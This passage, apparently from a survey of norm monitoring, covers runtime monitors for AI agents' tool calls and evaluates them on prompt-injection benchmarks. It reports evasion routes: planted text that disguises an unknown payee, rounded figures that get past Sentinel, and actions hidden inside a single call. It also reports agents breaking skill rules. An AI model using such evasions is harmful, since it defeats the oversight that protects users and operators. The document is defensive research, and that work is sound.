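Checking one step ahead is often not enough. In one example, a system starts by taking one of two branches. One is safe, while the other passes through two harmless states and then reaches a forbidden one, with no exit on the way. A guard that checks only the next state allows the first move down the bad branch because that state is harmless. By the time it detects the forbidden state, it can only allow the violation or halt the system.

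Alechina and colleagues show that a guard with enough lookahead can perfectly enforce any safety norm (a norm whose violations always show up within a finite stretch of events). If the norm only forbids certain states, a one-step lookahead and a list of prohibited next states are enough. But some norms written in linear temporal logic (LTL) need a lookahead as long as the longest path through the system that visits no state twice, which can include nearly every state.

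A guard cannot perfectly enforce an obligation that has no deadline. Suppose an agent may wait or pay at each step, and must eventually pay. If the guard always permits waiting, the agent can wait forever. The guard can guarantee payment only by being stricter than the norm, for example by forcing payment after five steps, which rules out agents who would have paid at the sixth.

These results assume that the institution has a finite description of everything the agents could do. Even then, checking that a guard never halts the system is hard, with a proven general bound of doubly exponential time. In an open marketplace nobody has such a description, so a guard is mostly limited to cases like N1, where the history and the requested action are enough to determine whether the action would violate the norm.

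### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on its environment through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like send an email or transfer money. The log records each tool's name, inputs and result, so the events are already close to the facts in a formula. The software that carries out the calls can check each one with a monitor before executing it.

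Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, run each proposed call on a copy of the simulated environment. They run it in the original only if the monitor finds no violation in the copy, so a blocked call leaves no effects to undo. One call often makes several facts true at once, and they warn that sending these facts to the monitor as successive steps is a mistake that is easy to overlook. It makes every time limit run out too early. In the marketplace, an approval logged as three steps would use up all the time the buyer has to pay.

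*VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a monitor for agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill usually comes with rules in plain English, but nothing makes the agent follow them. In one recorded run, an agent had to estimate a camera's movement and validate the estimate before using it. It validated only the final output, although no single call looked wrong.

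VIGIL first turns the log into events with named inputs. A language model then translates the skill's rules into a small policy language with six standard forms. N1 would use the form for precedence (a refund only after an approval with the same refund number), and N2 the form for a response within a set number of events. For each rule, VIGIL runs one query on a solver, a program that checks whether logical constraints can all be true together. The constraints are the recorded facts and the rule. If they conflict, the agent has broken the rule, and the solver identifies the event responsible.

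VIGIL blocks a pending call if it would break a prohibition or lacks a precondition. When the run ends, any obligation still unmet counts as a violation. This avoids the problem of obligations that have no deadline, because an agent's task, unlike a marketplace, does end.

In a test on 152 runs, VIGIL, the monitor built by Li and colleagues, found 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on 80 compliant runs. AgentSpec, which checks one proposed action at a time against its rules, found 34 and raised 12 false alarms. A language model that read the whole run found 48 and raised 5. VIGIL and the language model performed about equally on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert agents from their tasks. VIGIL raised 298 correct alarms and 35 false ones, and the language model raised 297 and 34. A single action is usually enough to detect those violations, so memory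 of earlier events adds little.

Almost half of the 152 runs contain a violation, which makes the monitor's alarms more likely to be correct than they would be if violations were rare. At the same error rates, if only 1% of runs contained a violation, about 9% of the alarms would be correct. In a separate study of 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date. The agent's version check did not confirm a suitable version, but the agent continued.

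VIGIL missed a violation when a script created an archive and deleted the original file within a single call, so neither action appeared in the log. It raised a false alarm when the language model left out the word "bulk" while translating a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. None of the mistakes came from the solver. When the researchers removed the inputs of each call, such as file paths and target objects, from the events, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. The average check took 4.38 seconds, of which translation took 4.05 and the solver took 0.27. An operator can store the translated rules and reuse them.

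### What existing records leave out

Kekatos and colleagues evaluated how well temporal rules work by replaying records that researchers already use to test agents through MonPoly. Like N1, each of their five general rules requires approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

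On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, a collection of attacks spread over several calls, the rules flagged 347 of 483 (71.8%). Two other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof that its algorithm is correct, also flagged 347, so the errors are unlikely to come from the software that applies the rules. Results were weakest on R-Judge, where the rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, and rules about the order of actions help little with those, as with N3.

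The rate of false alarms is high largely because the records rarely contain approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains one, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records do. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore flags every transfer, and Kekatos and colleagues admit that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. All three collections also lack real timestamps, so they can't be used to test norms with deadlines in hours or days. The researchers had to write their own logs to test these. MonPoly applied the time limits correctly on those logs, but this doesn't show that rules with time limits catch real violations.

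Rules that use more of the history did better where the records allowed it. One such rule flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data. In the banking runs, this lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, a difference of only five runs out of 25. The share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across all the models in the benchmark, 75 harmless runs were no longer flagged. None were newly flagged, but this was guaranteed because narrowing a rule can never add alarms.

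The payee rule also shows why the source of a monitor's data matters. Text planted in a message could make an unknown payee look like a known one, and this stopped the rule from flagging 94% of the banking attacks it had previously caught. The researchers then changed the rule to treat a payee as known only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent itself had made. This blocked the trick in every case they tested and did not change the results on ordinary runs. It would not help if the account system were compromised.

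Turning tool names into facts also caused errors. An early version treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. Two tools for the messaging service Slack have those letters in their names, so 595 calls counted as approvals and suppressed later alarms. No change to the temporal formulas could have fixed this, but correcting the treatment of tool names raised the share of attacks detected in the Slack runs from 40.3% to 63.9%.

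Kekatos and colleagues propose that future records include twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval number, the state before and after the action, and how much the monitor can trust the source. But extra fields won't help if nobody has a chance to approve anything, as in AgentDojo, where the user sends only one message, at the start. In τ-bench, a benchmark where agents must ask customers to confirm changes, the customer clearly gives permission before the first change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. Those runs would suit a norm like N1 well, but τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot measure how many a monitor would catch.

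## Monitoring when some actions cannot be seen

The monitors described so far receive every event. Suppose instead that the marketplace's monitor can read the payment system but not the supervisor's account, so it records payments but not approvals. At step 3 it records a refund of 620. The seller broke N1, because the supervisor approved it only at step 4. If the approval had come at step 2 and the complaint at step 4, the refund would have been lawful, but the monitor would have recorded the same payments.

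The forward-chaining rule for N1 reports a violation whenever its store holds no approval. Without access to approvals, it would report every refund above 500, much as the rule of Kekatos and colleagues flagged every transfer in AgentDojo. A more cautious monitor treats an unseen approval as unknown and gives no verdict. It makes no false accusations, but it misses nearly every seller who pays without approval. Researchers have proposed several ways to recover some of the missing verdicts.

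### What a monitor with gaps can detect

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) starts from the set of all runs that a system could produce. A norm is the subset of runs that comply with it. A monitor is a function m that maps each run r to the set m(r) of runs that might be taking place, given what the monitor observed. For the payment monitor, m(r) contains every run with the same payments as r at the same steps.

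The verdict depends on what m(r) contains:

- The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) violates the norm.
- It detects compliance if every run in m(r) complies.
- It gives no verdict if m(r) contains runs of both kinds.

The monitor has no verdict here because it missed the decisive event. This differs from "not yet decided", which means that the verdict depends on events still to come.

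A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it detects is real (no false alarms), complete if it detects every real violation (100% recall), and sufficient if it is both. Bulling and colleagues also call a monitor correct if m(r) always contains the run that really took place. A correct monitor is sound, because if every run in m(r) violates the norm, the real run does too. Gaps in observation therefore lower a monitor's recall, while false alarms come from other problems, such as a noisy camera or a wrong assumption about which runs are possible.

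The payment monitor is correct, and therefore sound, but it detects almost no violations. For any refund above 500 that is not the first event, there is a possible run in which the supervisor approved it beforehand. The monitor can still clear sellers, because if no refund above 500 went out, every run in m(r) complies with N1.

Other monitors catch some violations and miss the rest. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, a system repeatedly chooses between a permitted state and a forbidden one, and the monitor sees only the first choice. If the system first chooses the forbidden state, every run in m(r) violates the norm, so the monitor detects the violation. If it first chooses the permitted state, m(r) contains one compliant run, in which the system always chooses the permitted state, and many runs in which it later chooses the forbidden one. The monitor therefore cannot determine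 whether the system violated the norm.

A designer can test whether a correct monitor is sufficient by looking for an unlawful run that has a lawful run in its set. One such pair shows that the monitor will miss a violation. The two versions of the marketplace run, with the approval at step 4 and at step 2, are such a pair for N1.

### Combining monitors

The most direct remedy is to add a second monitor that sees what the first one misses. Bulling and colleagues define the combination of two monitors as the intersection of their sets of possible runs, so a run remains possible only if it fits both monitors' observations.

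Two monitors can reach a verdict together even if neither ever reaches one alone. Suppose that exactly one of two departments, sales or finance, must sign each refund. Each department either signs or does not, so four runs are possible.

| Run | Sales signs | Finance signs | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Violated |
| 2 | Yes | No | Complied with |
| 3 | No | Yes | Complied with |
| 4 | No | No | Violated |

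A monitor that sees only the sales department can narrow the possibilities to runs 1 and 2 or to runs 3 and 4. Each pair contains a lawful and an unlawful run, so the monitor cannot reach a verdict. A monitor that sees only finance cannot reach one either. Together, the two monitors can identify the run. A single monitor that reports only whether both departments signed would not be enough, because it would detect run 1 but could not tell run 4 from runs 2 and 3.

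Bulling and colleagues show that a monitor with one yes-or-no question suffices only if the question divides the runs exactly as the norm does. A complicated norm would therefore need an equally complicated question, but combining simple monitors avoids the need for one.

The marketplace also needs a monitor that reads approvals. The payment monitor shows that the refund happened at step 3, and the approval monitor shows that the approval happened at step 4. In every run consistent with both records, the refund comes before the approval, which violates N1. This works because both monitors record times on the same clock. If they recorded only that a refund and an approval had occurred, either could have come first, and it would remain unclear whether N1 was violated.

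Each added monitor costs money and needs access to information that its owner may not want to share. Someone must also pool the observations, which agents that monitor each other may have no reason to do. An error in one monitor can also make the combined result wrong. If the approval log wrongly shows an approval at step 2, the real run drops out of the intersection and the combined monitor wrongly reports that the seller complied. If no run fits both logs, the intersection is empty. By the definitions above, the monitor then detects both a violation and compliance, so an implementation has to check for an empty intersection.

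### Replacing the norm with one the monitor can check

If better observation would take too many resources, the institution can change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can run on each state. Two states look the same to the monitor if every test gives the same result on both, and two runs look the same if their states do at every step. As in the framework of Bulling and colleagues, the monitor reaches a verdict on a run only when the runs that look the same all violate the norm or all comply with it.

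Their example is a road with a speed limit of 60 mph. Cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, and a camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. It therefore catches cars at 80 but can't distinguish cars at 70, which break the limit, from cars at 60, which don't. Raising the limit to 70 would remove the problem, because the camera can detect every violation of that limit. Every driver caught would also have broken the original limit, but drivers at 70 would not be caught.

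The procedure by Alechina and colleagues takes an ideal norm and a monitor's questions, and constructs a norm that the monitor can check perfectly and that leaves as few violations of the ideal norm undetected as possible. This criterion is useful only if the new norm must also permit everything the ideal norm permits. Otherwise, a ban on driving could replace a speed limit, since it would leave no speeding undetected.

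N1 has several possible replacements, depending on what the monitor can see besides payments.

| Replacement for N1 | The monitor needs to see | Violations it misses | Lawful refunds it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refunds above 500 | Payments | None | All refunds above 500 that the supervisor approved first |
| No refund above 500 before the supervisor has logged in since the request | Payments and logins | Refunds paid after the login but before the approval | None |
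| No refund above 500 before an approval in the approval form | Payments and form entries | None | Refunds that the supervisor approved only by chat |

The login rule works like the higher speed limit. The supervisor cannot approve a refund without logging in, so a refund paid before any login is certainly a violation. In the six-event run, the monitor catches the seller's violation at step 3 if the supervisor first logged in just before approving at step 4. The monitor misses it if the supervisor had logged in earlier but not yet looked at the request.

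The form rule flags sellers who had a valid approval by chat. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the institution has announced. If it announces that only the form counts, a seller who relies on a chat message breaks the new norm and the flag is correct, but the supervisor then has to fill in a form for every approval. If it keeps the old norm and monitors the new one without telling anyone, the flags are false alarms.

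Alechina and colleagues want agents to know the norm actually in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But agents can also exploit this knowledge. A driver who knows about the camera can drive at 70, and a seller who knows about the login rule only has to wait for the supervisor to log in. The institution may also lack the power to change the norm. Criado and Such point out that an online market cannot rewrite trading law to suit its own records.

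### Reconstructing unseen actions

Criado and Such infer some of the missing actions from what happened before and after, without changing the norm or the sensors. In their example, robots move between six offices, a to f, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices a, d and e respectively, and the monitor is given these positions. At the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, while robots 2 and 3 leave d and e unseen. At the next step, a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b. Robot 3 must have been in a after the first step, so its unseen move was from e to a. Robot 1 was in a when that move began, so robot 3 broke the norm. Robot 2 could only have gone from d to a or to e. Both were occupied, so it broke the norm too, although the recordings don't show which office it entered.

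In Criado and Such's terms, robot 3's violation is "identified" because the forbidden action is known, while robot 2's is only "discovered" because it is unclear which forbidden action it took. Criado and Such suggest assuming the least serious of the possible violations where a presumption of innocence applies. The conclusion that robot 2 committed a violation also depends on the rule that every robot moves at every step, since robot 2 might have done nothing wrong if it could have stayed in d.

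They give two algorithms. Full reconstruction lists every combination of actions by the unseen agents that fits the known facts before and after the step, then keeps the actions that appear in all of these combinations. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of unseen agents. Ten unseen agents with four possible moves each would have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.

Approximate reconstruction handles each agent separately, so the same case has only 40 moves to check. If an agent has only one possible move left, the algorithm adds it to the record, updates the known facts and goes through the remaining agents again. It stops when nothing changes. If an agent still has several possible moves and all of them are forbidden, the algorithm reports a discovered violation.

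Criado and Such compared both algorithms with a monitor that uses only observed actions. The table shows the share of violations each detected in simulated buildings with 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. The figures in brackets are identified and discovered violations.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | Full reconstruction | Approximate reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 32% | 38% (32 + 6) |
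| 40% | 32% | 68% | 72% (67 + 5) |
| 60% | 56% | 88% | 91% (88 + 3) |
| 80% | 76% | 99% | 99% (99 + 0) |

Full reconstruction was mostly too slow to run in buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. With cameras in 40% of the corridors in these buildings, approximate reconstruction detected 52% of violations, compared with 31% when using observed actions alone.

Approximate reconstruction helps more when agents have fewer choices. In the large buildings with as few corridors as possible, it detected 98% of violations, compared with 51% without it. When corridors connected every pair of offices, it detected 56%, compared with 42% without it. Most marketplaces probably resemble the well-connected building, because a seller can do many things at any moment.

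Treating agents separately also loses information when their actions depend on each other. Criado and Such tested this in random scenarios where some actions are possible only if another agent acts at the same time. With up to five agents and 40% of actions observed, full reconstruction detected 56% of violations, approximate reconstruction 45%, and the ordinary monitor 32%. In larger random scenarios, approximate reconstruction detected 44% of violations even when the chance of observing an ordinary action was zero, compared with 2% for the ordinary monitor. Much of the information it used in that case must come from the simulator's assumptions, such as that the monitor always knows when an agent did nothing.

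Reconstruction could help with N1 if approvals leave a trace elsewhere. Suppose each approval reduces a visible refund budget, and the budget is 5,000 after step 3 and 4,380 after step 4. A monitor that reads the budget after every step can infer that the approval came at step 4, after the payment. If it reads the budget only at the start and end of the run, it can infer that an approval happened, but not whether it came in time.

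Violations of obligations are harder to detect than violations of prohibitions. One observed action is enough to prove that an agent broke a prohibition or met an obligation. But to prove that an agent failed to meet an obligation, Criado and Such's monitor must account for every agent's action at that step. For example, a buyer who seems to have broken N2 might have paid through a channel that the monitor does not cover.

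These inferences are sound only if the monitor has an accurate list of what each action requires and changes. Criado and Such assume that actions have fixed effects and that nothing else changes the environment. If an administrator could also lower the refund budget by hand, the monitor might infer an approval that never happened.

### Placing a limited number of sensors

An institution that cannot afford to observe everything has to choose which sensors to buy. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi treat this choice as an optimisation problem in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*. Each sensor has a price and reveals certain facts, and each norm has a value for the harm caused by violating it. The task is to find the set of sensors within the budget that maximises the total harm value of the norms they can together monitor.

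Suppose the marketplace has a budget of 8. A payment sensor and an approval sensor cost 3 each, an invoice sensor costs 2, and a sensor that reads all messages costs 8.

| Norm | Sensors needed | Total price | Harm if broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (refunds) | Payments, approvals | 6 | 8 |
| N2 (invoices) | Payments, invoices | 5 | 6 |
| N3 (courtesy) | Messages | 8 | 9 |

A simple method is to start with the most harmful violation, here N3, and buy the cheapest sensors that detect it. This uses up the whole budget and covers a harm of 9. A better method is to start with the highest ratio of harm to price, counting only the price of sensors that the institution has not yet bought. N1 has the best ratio, at 8 to 6, so the institution buys the sensors for payments and approvals. N2 then needs only the invoice sensor, at a price of 2. The budget of 8 therefore covers both N1 and N2, with a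 combined harm of 14.

Trying every set of sensors would always find the best set, but the number of sets doubles with each added sensor. Krzisch and colleagues tested both shortcuts on planning problems such as logistics and a driving scenario with a ban on drunk driving. Exhaustive search became impractical at a fairly small number of norms, while the shortcuts handled almost 300 norms in under a second. Both came closer to the best solution than a baseline that ranks sensors by how many norms each is relevant to. The shortcut that accounts for sensors already chosen was usually more accurate, though nobody could calculate the best solution for comparison on large problems.

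Two of their assumptions favour coverage. They assume that a sanction deters every violation a sensor could detect, so covering a norm prevents all the harm from breaking it. Their measure also ignores how often agents break a norm, so a norm that nobody is tempted to break counts as much as one that agents break every day, if a single violation of each does the same harm.

Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, combines choosing sensors with reasoning about unseen actions. Her example is a smart home with three norms. Nobody may turn the thermostat up, nobody may turn it down, and nobody may open a window while the air conditioner is on. A sensor on the air conditioner, which also covers the thermostat, costs 5, and a sensor on the window costs 1. The budget is 5, which is not enough for both.

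The cheap window sensor detects almost no violations by itself, because it records when someone opens a window but not whether the air conditioner was on at the time. The monitor starts with the fact that the air conditioner is off. After each step, it keeps only the facts that no unseen action could have changed, so it drops this one as soon as someone could have switched the air conditioner on unseen. The expensive sensor detects every violation of both thermostat norms, so it is the better purchase even though it uses the whole budget. One more unit of budget would cover the window norm as well.

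In Criado's simulations, her selection method detected more violations than other methods that are fast enough for practical use. It did slightly worse than optimal methods that are too slow. She assumes that the monitor's observations can be incomplete but are never wrong.

### When the missing facts are outside the agent's record

A language-model agent's log usually contains every tool call, so the monitor may see every action but still lack the facts that make one a violation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names, and the assistant shares them all. One is a planning document that only human resources and management may read, but nothing in the conversation, the file name or the tool's response reveals this.

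*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents PhantomPolicy, a benchmark with eight categories. In each case, an honest user asks for an action that looks reasonable, but the facts that make it a violation are missing from everything the agent sees.

| Category | The hidden fact |
|---|---|
| Context boundary | The conversation began in an internal channel, and the recipient is outside the organisation |
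| Text-output leakage | Figures that the user typed into the chat are confidential |
| Oversharing | One document in a shared folder is restricted |
| Audience restriction | Only certain people may receive the document |
| Accumulated session leakage | A document that the agent read earlier is confidential |
| Cross-context dataflow | A confidential document is about the outside party who will receive it |
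| High-value resource protection | An email thread that looks routine belongs to a live legal matter |
| Temporal validity | The recipient has left, or their contract has ended |

There are 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones with similar actions. Wu and Gong ran five models on all 120 cases, and people reviewed all 600 traces. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They committed violations in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%) and in 18 of 300 safe ones. The models were instructed to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong acknowledge probably raised these numbers.

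When the researchers added the organisation's general rules to the instructions, violations in risky runs fell to 122 of 300 (40.7%). Violation rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models still didn't know which files or people the rules applied to, so much of the improvement probably came from general caution.

Wu and Gong's own monitor, Sentinel, has access to the missing facts. It keeps a graph of the organisation's people, documents, projects and groups, with details such as who may read a document and whether a contact is still active. When an agent tries to send, share or delete something, Sentinel applies the action to a temporary copy of the graph and checks seven conditions on that copy. It allows the action, blocks it, or asks the user for clarification. It asks when the graph lacks a fact it needs or when it finds certain less serious problems.

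Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. In one case, an agent reads a partner overview and an internal financial report. Reading either document is harmless, but the agent then tries to email a summary of both to an outside partner. Sentinel draws a link from each document to the recipient and blocks the email because the report is internal.

For comparison, Wu and Gong built a simple filter that searches visible content for signs such as sums of money and words like "salary". They don't claim it is equal to commercial products.

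| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 122 of 304 (40%) | 5 of 296 | 68.8% |
| Sentinel | 267 of 304 (88%) | 5 of 295 | 93.0% |

The filter's main weakness is low recall, as Bulling and colleagues' definitions would suggest for a monitor that lacks information. Most of the violations it missed contained no visible sign it could have searched for.

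Sentinel missed 37 violations. Twenty-four were in cases designed to be risky, and mostly involved important email threads or information that the agent had gathered over a session. In ten of them Sentinel asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong count as a miss. The other 13 were in cases designed to be safe, where a model did something the designers had not expected. Sentinel caught only 5 of the 18 violations in these safe cases, compared with 262 of 286 in the risky ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the overall recall of 88% depends heavily on Sentinel's conditions and the test cases covering the same eight categories.

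Sentinel's check for confidential figures looks for exact sums and percentages from known documents, so an agent that rounds a figure would get past it. The check also covers only tool calls, so it cannot catch confidential information in a direct reply to the user.

In the main test, the graph contained every fact that the cases required. In a separate test, Wu and Gong removed people and documents from the graph at random. Recall was 100% with the full graph, 87% with 90% of the entries and 52% with half of them. There were no false alarms at any level.

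Some facts affected recall far more than others. Removing the most connected outside contact lowered it by 23 percentage points, while 8 of the 26 people and documents that the researchers tested individually made no difference. Recall fell to 40% without the labels that mark people and documents as internal or external, but only to 90% without the labels for permitted readers. An organisation that can maintain only part of such a graph therefore faces much the same choice as one with a limited budget for sensors. Wu and Gong recommend starting with frequent outside contacts and heavily used documents.

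They describe building the graph as an engineering challenge rather than a research barrier, because the data already exists in staff directories and document systems, but elsewhere in the paper they call acquiring this knowledge the hard problem. The second description fits their results better, since losing a tenth of the entries lowered recall by 13 points. The graph also has to stay current. If a lawyer's contract ends in March and nobody updates the directory until May, Sentinel will allow confidential emails to that lawyer for two months.

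## Choosing who monitors and giving them a reason to do it

Sentinel, like most of the monitors described so far, is a central monitor, which means one component receives all the observations and applies all the norms. The alternatives are to use a network of monitors or to have the agents do the monitoring themselves.

| | Central monitor | Network of monitors | Agents monitor one another |
|---|---|---|---|
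| What it sees | Whatever its own sensors and logs deliver | Each monitor's part of the environment, plus what its neighbours pass on | Whatever the agents come across or agree to check |
| Who bears the cost | The institution | The institution, which also pays for the messages | The agents |
| Whom one must trust | The monitor's operator | Every monitor that supplies or relays an observation | Agents with interests of their own |
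| How it fails | An outage stops all monitoring | A broken link delays or hides violations | Nobody checks, or the agents lie or collude |

A central monitor is the simplest to reason about because all the evidence is in one place. But it needs more resources as the system grows, and a monitor with fixed resources, like the one Criado designed, has to leave some things unobserved. A network of monitors can process observations in parallel and keep partly working when one of them fails.

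### Sharing observations in a network

In *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, Testerink, Dastani and Meyer describe a network in which each monitor has its own set of norms and can observe certain facts directly. At every step, each monitor sends its observations to the monitors it is linked to, which pass them on, so an observation takes one step to cross each link. Each monitor keeps a list of the states the environment could have been in at each recent step and deletes those that conflict with the observations it receives. As in the framework of Bulling and colleagues, a monitor reports a violation once every history that remains possible violates one of its norms, but here an observation that arrives late can still settle whether a violation occurred at an earlier step.

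Their example is a road with a priority lane. A car in that lane must leave it or have a permit before traffic becomes dense. One monitor observes the lane, another observes traffic density, and a third observes permits. The density monitor holds the norm and is linked to the other two.

At step 1, a car without a permit is on the lane and traffic is light. At step 2, traffic becomes dense while the car is still there without a permit, so the driver breaks the norm. The driver obtains a permit at step 3, too late to prevent the violation. The density monitor observes the dense traffic at step 2, but its latest information about the car is from step 1. By step 2 the car could be on or off the lane, with or without a permit, and only one of these four combinations is a violation. At step 3, the density monitor receives the other monitors' observations from step 2, which rule out the other three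 combinations. It then reports the violation, which none of the three monitors could have detected alone.

If the lane monitor held the norm, the verdict would come at step 4, because information about permits would have to cross two links. The choice of which monitor holds a norm therefore affects how soon a violation is detected. In the marketplace, a payment monitor with a direct link to the approval monitor would detect the seller's violation of N1 at step 3, because by then it would have the information that no approval had come at step 1 or 2. With a third monitor between them, it would detect the violation at step 4.

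Testerink and colleagues show that if a monitor can detect a violation at all, it does so within as many steps as there are monitors in the network. But a monitor may never detect a violation if no chain of links connects it to a fact it needs. In the road example, losing the middle monitor would cut off the other two from each other. Extra links would give them another route, but would also mean sending more messages.

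The method also requires all monitors to stay synchronised, which is hard to arrange across a large system. The number of possible states doubles with each added fact, so 20 facts allow about a million states per step. Testerink and colleagues present their algorithms only as prototypes. The method has no defence against a monitor that passes on a false observation, which would mislead every monitor that relies on it.

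### Why agents leave monitoring to others

The institution runs the monitors in such a network, so it can program them to watch. Agents that monitor one another need a reason to make the effort.

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents and one post in five violates a norm. An agent loses 0.1 units of utility by checking a post, and each violation that gets through does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all the agents. A check prevents 2 units of harm on average, far more than the 0.1 the checker loses. But the checker's own share of that benefit is only 0.002, so it ends up 0.098 worse off. Every other agent faces the same calculation, so nobody checks.

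The institution could pay checkers out of the fines for violations. In an open system, however, an agent that owes a fine can leave and rejoin under a new name. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* therefore pays them in scrip, a virtual money that is valid only inside the system. The agents want to publish posts, and a norm forbids abusive or copyrighted content. In the simpler version, violations are accidental and occur in a fixed share *b* of posts. Each round has four steps:

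1. A randomly chosen agent submits a post, for which it needs at least one token.
2. It gives one token to another randomly chosen agent.
3. All agents with fewer than *k* tokens volunteer to check the post, and a randomly chosen volunteer does so.
4. If the post complies, it appears. If not, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent that has enough tokens pays the checker 1/*b* tokens.

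If 20% of posts violate the norm, a checker earns five tokens for each violation it finds, which averages one token per check, the same as the price of a post.

A random agent pays the checker because transfers between agents keep the total number of tokens constant. If the institution collected and paid out the tokens, chance could change how many were in circulation. With too few, agents could not post, and with too many, nobody would need to volunteer. Charging the agent that submitted the bad post would also keep the total constant, but every agent would then need six tokens to post instead of one. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, add that each agent pays the same on average either way, because the violations are accidental.

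### What a check is worth

In this example, an agent has no tokens and posts once a day. It gains 1 from each published post, loses 0.1 from each check it does, and values a payoff tomorrow at 90% of the same payoff today. The example leaves out the random payments between agents.

A check gives this agent a one-in-five chance of earning five tokens, enough for its next five posts. Each post is worth 0.8 on average, because checkers will discard one in five. Allowing for the delay, the five posts are worth 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59), or about 2.95. A one-in-five chance of them is worth 0.59, well above the cost of 0.1, so the agent volunteers.

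If the agent already had 17 tokens, it would not need the new ones for another 17 days. The same chance would then be worth 0.59 × 0.9¹⁷, or 0.098, which is less than the check costs. In practice the agent would stop volunteering well before it had 17 tokens, because it can put off checking until it is running low. An agent that is always the only volunteer can wait until its last token, but one competing with hundreds of others has to start earlier.

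The proof therefore has to find a threshold *k* that suits each agent when all the others use it. If everyone uses the same threshold, the distribution of tokens settles into a predictable pattern, so each agent can estimate how many other volunteers it will face. Its best response is also a threshold, which rises with the one the others use. If the agents are patient enough, the best response at some threshold is to use the same threshold as everyone else. This is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its behaviour alone.

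In this equilibrium a volunteer checks every post and no violation gets through. This requires many patient agents, accidental violations, and checkers that never miss a violation. Tokens also have to be scarce. More tokens help at first, because more agents can post, but if the average holding reaches the threshold, volunteers can disappear altogether. In another equilibrium, everyone's threshold is zero and nobody checks. The paper suggests that the institution announce the equilibrium with monitoring and ask agents to follow it.

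The random payments weaken the incentive to check. An agent that never checks anything still receives tokens from other agents' posts, and it does not have to pay a checker while it holds fewer than five. The proof builds on older scrip systems, in which agents could earn tokens only by working. According to the paper, the older argument carries over almost unchanged, but its proof sketch does not address this kind of free riding. If checking takes a lot of work, an agent might do better by relying on the random payments and posting less often.

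Checking every post is also not always worthwhile for the community. By the paper's formula, it is worthwhile only if the harm from a violation exceeds (*b* + α)/*b*, where α is the cost of a check and a post is worth 1. With the numbers above, the harm has to exceed 1.5. If only one post in 100 violated the norm, the harm would have to exceed 11.

### Deliberate violations

Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents gain from breaking the norm and choose whether to do so. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then earn nothing, so they would stop looking and report every post as fine. With nobody looking, agents would once again gain from submitting bad posts.

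The mechanism therefore leaves some posts unchecked. Suppose a bad post is worth 2 to its author and a good one 1. If the institution waits until posts are submitted and then chooses half of them to be checked, a bad post is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. In general, the share to check is 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the value of a bad post.

The designer also chooses a tolerable rate of bad submissions, such as 1%, and the reward for finding one is then 100 tokens. The institution tracks the actual rate. If it rises to 2%, the institution has 75% of posts checked, which makes violations unprofitable. If it falls to 0.5%, the institution stops the checks until agents violate the norm more often. The designer can set any target above zero, but not zero itself, because checkers earn tokens only when they find violations.

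With a low target, somebody must have 100 tokens to pay the reward, but the average agent in the paper's simulations has two. Taking one token from each of 100 agents would avoid this problem, and the researchers tested a small version of that idea.

They simulated 1,000 agents with 2,000 tokens, a threshold of five and a 20% rate of bad posts. Over a million rounds, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theory's prediction. The distance between the two, which combines the differences in the share of agents holding each number of tokens, stayed below 0.005, or below 0.05 with 100 agents. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the distribution approached the prediction within about five rounds per agent. When five agents paid one token each instead of one agent paying five, the system was just as stable, but more agents had no tokens.

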